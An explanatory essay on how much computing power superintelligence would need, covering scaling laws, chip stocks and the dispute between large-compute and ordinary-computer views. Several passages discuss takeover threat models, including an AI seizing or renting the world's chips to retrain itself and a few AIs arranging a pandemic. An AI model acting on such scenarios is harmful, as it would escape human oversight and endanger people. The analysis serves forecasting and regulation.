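# How much computing power superintelligence would need, and what that means for forecasts and regulation

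## What compute is and the different ways a superintelligence could need it

Compute is the work that computer chips do, or their capacity to do it. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers' estimates of how much compute it would need differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Some expect that only enormous clusters of chips could produce it. Others think that one ordinary computer might be enough, or that the world's existing chips would be enough once AI systems carry out the research. The disagreement matters for forecasts because people can measure how fast compute grows and project that growth forward. It also matters for regulation because some laws and proposed agreements rely on counting chips or measuring the size of training runs, which would achieve little against a system that needed only one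 ordinary computer.

### Units and uses

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The total amount of computation is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it does per second. A claim that human-level AI needs "10^15" is ambiguous unless it specifies which unit it uses.

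Developers use compute for training, inference and experiments. A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the model, mostly by adjusting the parameters until the model predicts text well. Inference compute is used to run the finished model. Experiment compute is used for trial runs in which researchers look for better methods. It is easy to overlook because it doesn't directly produce anything to sell, but it can be the largest of the three. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, from a research group that tracks AI hardware and progress, cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to neither inference nor training runs, so most of it probably went to research.

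For training there is a convenient rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. To predict one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two FLOP per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The rule leaves out some smaller computations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N should include only the parameters used per token.

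For a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 2×10^13 tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × 10^12 × 2×10^13, or about 1.2×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, and listed it as the largest known training run up to then. The group also estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

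Running the same model takes far less compute than training it. Each token of output takes only the two forward operations per parameter, or 2×10^12 FLOP. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs about 10^14 FLOP/s, and it would have to write for about 38,000 years to use as much compute as its training did.

### Scaling laws and effective compute

Much of the confidence in compute comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as the model, its training text and its compute grow. The error is usually the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over the text. A model that always gives the right token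 a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, about 2.08. Researchers also report the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, or 8 in this example.

A common form of the law is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that remains at any scale, because even a perfect model could not fully predict text. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. A, B, α and β are positive constants that researchers estimate by training many smaller models and fitting the curve to the results.

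The exponents determine how much compute progress takes. Suppose that α and β are both 0.3, a round figure close to published fits. A developer with ten times the compute then does best to increase N and D by the same factor, about 3.2 each, and both penalties shrink by a factor of about 1.4. Halving the penalties takes roughly a hundred times the compute. These returns are predictable, but each further halving takes another hundredfold increase. The formula predicts only loss. Researchers have fitted curves from loss to scores on particular tests, but nobody knows what loss, if any, would correspond to superintelligence, and later training and extra inference compute can add abilities that the pretraining loss does not reflect.

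Better methods change the constants. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, compared with an earlier method. A method that reaches the same loss with a quarter of the FLOP is four times as efficient. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this factor, so 1.2×10^26 FLOP used with the new method count as 4.8×10^26 FLOP with the old one. The factor is the same at every scale if an improvement lowers only A and B. But if an improvement raises α or β, the factor grows with the size of the run, so it has to be stated for a particular scale. Such a method is called a scale-dependent algorithm. The dispute depends a good deal on how many past improvements were scale-dependent.

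### The chips of late 2026

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines this unit as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. According to the conversion in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), one H100-equivalent is about 2×10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that AI chips can use.

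The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has the computing capacity of 1.475 million H100s. Its computing hardware draws up to 1,246 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 megawatts for San Diego. Training the 1.2×10^26 FLOP example on the whole site would take about a day and a half if the chips ran at a third of their peak. The ranking changes from month to month. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked an Amazon site used by Anthropic first. It also says that about one power estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

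Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock of AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

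The capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) has grown faster than these figures suggest. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it rose 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity rose 2.6-fold. Newer chips can improve much more at running models than in FLOP/s, so a forecaster who counts only FLOP/s will underestimate how many AI workers a set of chips can support.

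### Superintelligence and human-level AI

A human-level AI can do what capable people can do. A superintelligence is far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify. The boundary is somewhat blurred, because a million copies of a human-level system, each working at ten times human speed, might achieve things that no human institution could, even if no single copy ever had a thought beyond a human's reach. An estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI is therefore relevant to superintelligence, although it is not an estimate of what superintelligence would need. If a gaming computer could run a human-level AI, a large data centre could plausibly run something much stronger.

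"Human-level" is also a loose term, and how it is defined can affect a compute estimate more than anything else. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI), sets the bar at the exceptionally inventive mathematician John von Neumann. It compares its estimate with a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast for running a human-parity system was 3×10^17 FLOP/s. The essay's estimate is at least three and a half orders of magnitude lower, although its bar is much higher. One possible explanation, which the essay offers as speculation, is that the forecasters pictured an enormous language model passing the easier test by brute force, while a system at von Neumann's level would require new ideas and might then need much less compute. If so, the two estimates don't conflict,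 because they describe different kinds of system.

### Five questions in one

"How much compute does superintelligence need?" can mean any of the following:

- How much does it take to discover a method that works?
- How much does it take to train the first system?
- How much does it take to run one copy?
- How much does it take to run enough copies to matter?
- What is the least that would do in principle, after years of refinement?

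The compute needed for discovery includes every failed experiment and, if AI systems do the research, their inference compute. The total could be huge even if using the resulting method takes little compute, but it could also be small. *Thoughts on hardware* points out that people do far more tinkering on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or a university group might be the first to find a much better algorithm. OpenAI's spending pattern in 2024 suggests that at least one leading company was betting on expensive experiments.

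The 6 × N × D rule and the scaling laws apply to training the first system, at least if it resembles present ones. Many people expect the first superintelligence to need one of the largest clusters on Earth, because the first working version of a technology is usually wasteful. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* regards even that as open. It also notes that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower when estimated from human brains, which learn in a few decades of operation, than when extrapolated from language models. Nobody has explained this discrepancy well, so the compute needed to run a system is a very poor guide to the compute needed to train it.

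To run a single copy, a machine needs enough memory to hold the parameters and must be able to fetch them quickly, in addition to having enough FLOP/s. One H100 could do the arithmetic for about twenty copies of the example model at 50 tokens a second, but at one byte per parameter the model takes up a terabyte, and the standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore spread a model over many chips that serve many users at once, which is efficient in a data centre but doesn't help someone with one computer.

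The number of copies needed depends on the task. *Thoughts on hardware* considers it probable that one or a few AIs with von Neumann's scientific ability could arrange the release of a new pandemic. Running an industrial economy without people could take far more computing power. If each robot needed 10,000 high-end chips to control it, an AI would depend on human labour for a long time. For office work, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run at once. It uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027 to work out how many top-end chips could be made, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run. The result is tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models, or about 1.9 billion using a cheaper one. Working around the clock, the agents using the most capable models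 would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. This comparison doesn't account for the quality of the work, but it suggests that if a superintelligence took about as much computing power to run as present models, a shortage of chips would not limit it for long.

The least computing power a superintelligence could need in principle depends on what algorithms are possible, and knowing that minimum wouldn't let us predict when anyone will reach it. In a discussion reproduced in *Thoughts on hardware*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, said he would not be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI onto "a home computer from 1995". He did not know whether getting close to that would take more like a hundred years or a thousand. Smaller improvements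 are already visible. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Its review of 2025 found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

Someone can consistently answer "little" to one of these questions and "a great deal" to another. *Thoughts on hardware* gives 75% odds that a single high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run a von Neumann-level AI at human speed, but only after researchers have spent a few years improving an algorithm that, according to the essay, still depends on important ideas nobody has had. A reader could accept that estimate and still believe that finding the algorithm will take more compute than the world now has. Conversely, someone could believe that the method is already known, so discovery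 will need almost no more compute, but that training will take a run a thousand times larger than any so far.

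## The case that superintelligence will take very large amounts of compute

People who expect superintelligence to need far larger training runs than today's usually begin with the history of AI. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), reviewed seventy years of research in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He concluded that general methods which exploit growing compute had beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject, "and by a large margin". Chess researchers had spent decades trying to program in what grandmasters know, but Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won mostly by searching huge numbers of positions. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. His explanation was that hand-built knowledge brings a quick gain and then levels off,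 while search and learning keep improving as long as chips get cheaper.

Sutton's claim is about which methods win as compute gets cheaper. It doesn't set a minimum amount of compute for any particular ability, and a method that followed his lesson perfectly might still run on a desktop computer. Arguing for a large minimum requires numbers, and the scaling laws provided some.

### What more compute has bought

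In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along smooth curves, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%, while the exact shape of the network made little difference. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they used. Their own model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and was trained on over four times as much text. It took about the same compute to train and did better on nearly every test. This result strengthened the case for compute by showing developers how to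 use it well, but it also showed that a better training method could clearly improve a model without any extra compute.

Scaling laws made very large training runs less risky to fund. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from trial runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Spending then rose, as the rough estimates below show. OpenAI has never published a figure for GPT-4, so that row uses outside estimates.

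| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2×10^21 | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3×10^23 | 150 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2×10^25 | 70 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5×10^26 | 25 |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Across AI as a whole, Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and attributes most of that growth to higher spending. One small vision network in its 2010 data took 3.5×10^14 FLOP to train, which a single H100 could now do in under a second.

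The early jumps in compute brought large improvements in test scores. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. GPT-2 got 32% after some extra training on question answering, GPT-3 got 44% and GPT-4 got 86%. Some of the gains came abruptly. Three smaller versions of GPT-3, the largest with 13 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, while the full version, with 175 billion, did much better. Believers in scale therefore give little weight to today's models failing at some task, because the next jump in compute may bring the ability.

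After GPT-4, the link between compute and capability is less clear. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect, according to the same article, that Grok 4's developer lacked the other companies' improvements in method.

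OpenAI's own figures raise a similar difficulty. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress and published OpenAI's record of it on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. On Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Test scores still rose quickly. The best score on Epoch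 AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one scale, went from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155 with GPT-5.2 Pro that December. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length.

A defender of scale can fairly answer that later training and long reasoning also use compute, so the companies were still relying on compute to make their models more capable. That is harder to check, because the companies rarely publish how much compute those stages take, and no scaling law for them has a record as long as the one for pretraining.

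Then pretraining itself sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Steady growth in compute would not produce this. With both exponents of the scaling law at 0.3 and compute growing fivefold a year, each year's fall in loss should be about a fifth smaller than the last. Either OpenAI suddenly used far more compute for pretraining, or its methods and data improved, or the measurement is misleading. Mowshowitz reports in *Don't Worry About the Vase* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement. Mowshowitz himself doubts that explanation, though OpenAI admits that the sample is small. Nobody outside the company can tell from the losses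 alone how much of the improvement came from more compute.

### Each step costs a multiple of the last

The scaling laws that give developers a reason to build bigger models also imply that each further improvement takes more compute than the last. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, each equal gain in ability requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Going from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP would then add only as much ability as going from 10^24 to 10^26 did, but would take a hundred times as many operations.

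If training compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold step takes a little under three years. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training grows more slowly, by about 3.5-fold a year, because chips also improve, so each step raises the cost about 36-fold. A developer that paid half a billion dollars for one run would pay about $18 billion for a run one step larger, $650 billion for the next and $23 trillion for the one after that, which is most of a year's output of the United States. According to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI by all companies combined is approaching $1 trillion a year. On these illustrative figures, developers could perhaps scale up by two more steps before they needed a much larger economy. Superintelligence would be enormously expensive but still affordable if it lies within those two steps, but nobody will reach it by scale alone if it lies five steps away.

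Some writers go further and conclude that diminishing returns make superintelligence unimportant or impossible. The technologist Ramez Naam compared designing minds to problems in chemistry, where the work grows much faster than the size of the problem. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it would have twice the team's designing power, but could only design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That successor would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so self-improvement would stall.

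The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that a program can copy itself, so its successor need never be less capable than the original. Naam also assumed a fixed amount of compute, but if each doubling of intelligence takes more computation than the last, an AI can get more. The steep growth in computation that mathematicians prove for hard problems usually applies to finding exact answers in the worst case, which few people need. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a problem that soon becomes intractable, yet researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the best possible.

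Gwern's more interesting reply is that a small advantage can be worth a lot. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an investor who beats the market by 1% every year can end up with a billionaire's fortune. In 2016 the strongest chess program had a rating of about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, had peaked at 2882. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% in a single game, which means about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and although each added neuron presumably brought less than the one before, humans have been to the Moon.

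Errors compound over a long piece of work. If any mistake ruins a 100-step task, a worker who errs on 1% of steps finishes it 37% of the time, and one who errs on 0.1% finishes it 90% of the time. A test of single steps would show the two as nearly equal, at 99% and 99.9%. So whether returns to compute look poor or excellent depends a good deal on the measure used, and intelligence has no natural unit that would settle which measure is right.

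*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and the mathematical model about 47%. Small gains per token compound, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the gap of 0.15 between GPT-4 and the later model makes the true text about three million times as probable under the later one. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but this is hardly more than an informed guess because, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the figures came out, nobody had forecast which abilities would appear at which loss.

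Gwern's reply is a good answer to Naam but does little to weaken the case for large compute. Gwern mostly accepts that each gain takes more compute than the last, and argues that the gains are worth it and that a capable AI could get the compute it needs. Someone persuaded by this should expect superintelligence to matter enormously and to take a very large amount of compute.

### The largest cluster first

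Even if a superintelligence could eventually run on little compute, the first one might need much more. In chess, the most powerful machine reached champion level first, and more efficient programs followed. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, needed purpose-built chips that examined about 200 million positions a second. In 2006 a program on an ordinary PC beat world champion Vladimir Kramnik while examining about 8 million a second. By 2009 a program on a mobile phone was playing at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

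If superintelligence takes a fixed amount of effective compute and everyone has the same methods, whoever has the largest cluster will get there first. A rival with a hundredth of the chips must wait for methods to become a hundred times as efficient, which takes a little over four years if efficiency triples every year. The leaders' margin over everyone else is also growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the largest was a Google site with the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s. Colossus 2 now has more than eighteen times that.

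Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written at length on the physical limits of AI, makes a related argument against a sudden takeoff, in which an AI goes from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he argues that training the first human-level AI will probably need a supercomputer at least as large as GPT-4's. Such an AI could not then hack or rent a machine thousands of times larger, because none exists.

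Cannell also calculated how fast an AI could retrain itself if it seized every high-end chip in the world. There were fewer than a million suitable chips at the time, which together could perform about 10^26 FLOP a day. Cannell supposed that a human-level system takes between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP to train, a range based on the human brain, and that each level above it takes ten times as much. A week on all those chips would not be quite enough to train one level above human at the upper figure, but might be enough for three at the lower. Cannell thought it unlikely that an AI could get more than a fraction of the chips, since only about a tenth might be available to rent at any time. If training works badly when spread across distant sites, the usable computing power falls by a further factor of 10 to 100.

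Growth in hardware has since weakened this bound. By the start of 2026 the world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, which can perform about 1.3×10^27 FLOP a day at the speed Cannell assumed. On the upper estimate, the first level above human would now take less than a day and the second about eight more days. Cannell foresaw that hardware growth would change the numbers, and argued that people would by then have stronger AI of their own to compete with. The practical obstacles to seizing all the chips also remain. But the bound has loosened fifteenfold in under three years, so it can't support much confidence about the next decade.

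The argument that the largest cluster will reach superintelligence first depends on everyone having the same methods. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI and the brain and wrote *Thoughts on hardware*, doubts that they will, because a much better algorithm may first turn up on one of the small clusters where most tinkering happens. Two earlier advances give his view some support. AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, trained on two gaming graphics cards in under a week. In 2017, a Google team introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and trained its larger version on eight chips in three and a half days. GPT-4 took around a million times as much compute as that transformer.

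Those examples also show the limits of the reply. The first transformer translated sentences only a little better than its rivals, and getting from there to models that reason took seven years and clusters thousands of times larger. A small group could find the crucial idea and still need a giant computer to turn it into a superintelligence. The computer's owner would then probably build it, or would at least have to agree to help. To succeed alone, the group would need a method that was already powerful at small scale. Cannell considers such a large, sudden improvement improbable, because evolution kept producing similar designs over hundreds of millions of years of selection for efficiency, and human researchers have now arrived at neural networks too. Cannell also points to video games, where programmers soon got nearly everything out of each new generation of hardware, and where no amount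 of cleverness will make a modern game engine run on a graphics card from 2000. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because game programmers knew what picture they wanted and roughly how to compute it, and nobody knows that about superintelligence.

The leading companies act as though both sides are partly right. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview quoted by Transformer that developers want to be sure they have "algorithmically got the right thing" before they commit compute to a large run. They look for ideas in many smaller experiments, then apply what works at the largest scale they can afford.

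### Matching a civilisation

Cannell's boldest argument is about the size of the opponent. A single human can't remake the world's technology in a week, so an AI that did so would have to outthink humanity as a whole, with all its laboratories, factories and computers. Suppose that a good design needs 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts to match one human brain, and that outthinking humanity takes the equivalent of 10 billion brains:

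10^10 brains × 10 GPUs = 10^11 GPUs

10^10 brains × 10 kW = 10^14 watts

That is 100 billion GPUs drawing 100 terawatts. At the start of 2026 the world had about one six-thousandth as many chips, and 100 terawatts is roughly five times the power humanity gets from all energy sources combined. A superintelligence of this kind could not appear soon unless it first invented far better hardware. Yudkowsky has suggested nanotechnology would provide it. A millionfold improvement would reduce the total to 100 megawatts and the equivalent of 100,000 GPUs, but Cannell thinks living cells are already about as good as practical nanotechnology can get.

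Most critics objected to the figure of 10 billion brains. Very few people are working on any one problem. Most are doing other jobs, resting or playing, and some are fighting each other. Those who do work on a problem spend much of their time coordinating with colleagues, and copies of one program might coordinate far more efficiently. At many important tasks, no number of average people can replace an expert. One critic thought that 10 million simulated humans would probably be enough, and that the true requirement might be at least five orders of magnitude below Cannell's estimate.

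Cannell replied that the 10 billion figure was for the thinking needed to invent an entirely new and much better kind of computing hardware, which Cannell compared with all the intellectual work that has gone into modern chip factories. Taking over the world would probably need less. The calculation is therefore an argument only against the scenario in which an AI gets far ahead by reinventing its own hardware. It is not an estimate for superintelligence in the ordinary sense, since an AI could be far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task without outthinking all of them at once.

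A more extreme version of the argument comes from two neuroscientists. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, conclude that energy needs rule out a superintelligence on present kinds of chip. They multiply four quantities:

E = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of one human brain, which the paper puts at 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation, and the paper puts it at 2.7×10^13. G is the number of humans the system must match, 8 billion, and s is the factor by which it must beat them. The paper sets s at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Multiplying the four values gives 7.8×10^24 watts, about 2% of the total output of the Sun. Even a system that had to beat only one person would need 9.7×10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating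 capacity of the United States.

The estimate depends almost entirely on f, which Stiefel and Coggan derived from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts, and one second of brain activity took more than eight hours to simulate. They scaled the power up to the number of neurons in a human brain, which gives 2.7 gigawatts, and divided that by the 12 watts a human brain uses. They then multiplied this power ratio by 30,000 because the simulation ran about that many times slower than real time. They used a power ratio of 9×10^8, but 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is about 2.3×10^8. Correcting the error lowers their estimate by a factor of four, but the estimate is so large that the conclusion doesn't change.

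The premise is a much bigger problem. Stiefel and Coggan hold that a machine must perform computations as complex as the brain's, at the same rate, to equal human intelligence, and they exclude programs that get the same result with less computation. But the computation needed to simulate a device in detail is a poor guide to the computation needed to do its job. Simulating every electron in a pocket calculator would overwhelm any supercomputer, even though a simple chip can do the same arithmetic. Stiefel and Coggan allow that leaving out biological detail might reduce the computation by a factor of a thousand, but they give no reason why the factor couldn't be a billion.

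Events since 2023 also count against the premise. By Stiefel and Coggan's figures, matching one human brain in real time takes about 3×10^14 watts. That is over 200,000 times the power drawn by the whole of Colossus 2, which is at most about 1.2×10^9 watts, and no AI data centre is much larger. Yet models running in such data centres now produce groundbreaking mathematics, which is surely among the highest human abilities. Stiefel and Coggan could reply that mathematics is only one domain and that their standard also requires all the others, including the ability to act and adapt. Even so, their theory implied that machines would need impossible amounts of power for this kind of work, and machines have done it with an ordinary industrial supply.

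Cannell's calculation has almost the same form as their equation, but with a far smaller value for f. It compares 10 kilowatts for the computer with 12 watts for the brain, which makes the computer about 800 times less efficient than the brain, rather than 27 trillion times. The table shows how much the answer depends on the power for each brain and the number of brains.

| Assumption | Power per brain matched | Brains to match | Total power |
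|---|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan, all of humanity | 3.2×10^14 W | 8 billion, times 3 | 7.8×10^24 W |
| Stiefel and Coggan, one person | 3.2×10^14 W | 1, times 3 | 9.7×10^14 W |
| Cannell's sum | 10 kW | 10 billion | 100 terawatts |
| 10 million brains | 10 kW | 10 million | 100 gigawatts |
| 100,000 brains | 10 kW | 100,000 | 1 gigawatt |

The fourth row's 100 gigawatts is about a twelfth of American generating capacity, and its 100 million GPUs are several times the world's stock of AI chips at the start of 2026. The last row would take a million GPUs, and Colossus 2 already has more than that. If Cannell's figure of 10 GPUs per brain is about right, one existing site could match the raw thinking power of 100,000 people, but only if someone had the software to run on it. Whether 100,000 tireless experts who share everything they learn would amount to a superintelligence depends on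 how well minds combine, which can't be determined by counting chips.

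## The case that an ordinary computer could be enough

People who think an ordinary computer could run a human-level AI mostly agree that language models need enormous clusters. They conclude that language models are a wasteful way of turning computation into intelligence, and that there is a far better algorithm that nobody has found yet. The best-known defenders of this view, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steven Byrnes, argue for it in different ways, and Yudkowsky's claims are much more extreme.

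### A 286 and a home computer from 1995

Yudkowsky made both claims in Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), a written conversation with the AI governance researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo asked how much more people could get out of existing hardware by improving algorithms alone, and mentioned an OpenAI estimate of a 44-fold improvement over seven years. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could "probably" get human-equivalent intelligence at human speed out of a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with less fine motor control. When Ngo narrowed the question to what human researchers could do in about a decade, Yudkowsky gave no figure for that period. He answered with his remark about a home computer from 1995, a level of efficiency he thought human ingenuity might need a hundred or a thousand years to get close to.

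A superintelligence would have to write the software for the 286, and human researchers would have a century or more to write it for the 1995 computer. Neither claim is a forecast of what the first superintelligence will run on.

The 286 is so slow that critics can test the claim about it with simple arithmetic. Seeing in real time seems to take at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. A 286 running at 12.5 million clock cycles a second would need about 1.1 seconds to apply a simple filter to a small greyscale image of 320 by 240 pixels. This assumes nine multiplications at 13 cycles each and nine additions at 7 cycles each, or 180 cycles per pixel. A robot that needed three images to work out where a ball was going would spend more than three seconds filtering them, and would miss the ball.

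This objection isn't decisive, because programmers who write vision software for slow machines often skip most of the pixels. Sampling one pixel in sixteen cuts the time to about 0.07 seconds, and the program can then process only the part of the image that matters in full detail. Human eyes similarly see sharply only near the centre of their view.

Memory is a harder limit. A 286 can address 16 megabytes, enough for about thirty novels as plain text, and no designer, however intelligent, can make it hold more. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for a system to do what humans do with so little stored knowledge. He also thinks the chip is too slow to make up for this by working everything out from scratch.

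Byrnes knows of no written justification for either of Yudkowsky's claims. In the conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he had specific ideas about how to build AGI, but that publishing them would do the world a disservice if they were right. Readers can therefore judge only his general arguments.

### One gaming PC

Byrnes argues that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough. The card performs about 8×10^13 FLOP/s, which is close to a million times the speed of a 1995 home computer and about as much as Byrnes thinks a human-level AI could need, judging from the brain. He doesn't think it matters much whether a 286 would also be enough, because gaming PCs are already so common and rules aimed at large data centres wouldn't cover them.

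| Computer | Who writes the software | Time for refinement | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 | A superintelligence | Not stated | Yudkowsky: "probably" |
| Home computer from 1995 | Human researchers | A hundred to a thousand years | Yudkowsky: would not be surprised |
| Gaming PC of January 2023, at human speed | Human researchers | About three years | Byrnes: 75% |
| Gaming PC of 2033, at a fifth of human speed or more | Human researchers | About three years | Byrnes: 85% |

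Byrnes's three-year period begins only once many researchers know how to build an AI that does science as well as von Neumann did. The period would be shorter if AIs helped with the work, and longer if a few people kept the method secret. Byrnes thinks that if his estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason is that researchers will have overlooked some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation. They might compensate with more hardware and still not have found the principle three years later.

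Those odds concern running a finished system. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes also guesses that training one from scratch could take something like one gaming GPU and a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. Taking GPT-4 as the reference, that is 2×10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of what GPT-3 took. In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s and train for a couple of weeks. Ten H100s would need about twelve days to do 2×10^22 operations at peak speed, or five weeks at a third of it, so his estimates are roughly consistent.

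### Why a much better algorithm might exist

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes of data, to specify both the brain and the rest of the body. The cortex, which Byrnes considers the main source of human intelligence, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. Evolution had little time to add complicated machinery after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Yet humans used the same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack.

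But a simple algorithm can still need a lot of compute. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writes in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, which take whole data centres to train. The brain's small blueprint is evidence that people could write the program down. To show that the program would run on a gaming card, Byrnes also needs his separate estimate of how much computation the brain does. Yudkowsky agrees that little hardware could be enough, but he distrusts all such estimates. He compares them to guessing a computer's electricity use from a person's, and expects that anyone who knew how AGI worked would find the comparison with biology useless.

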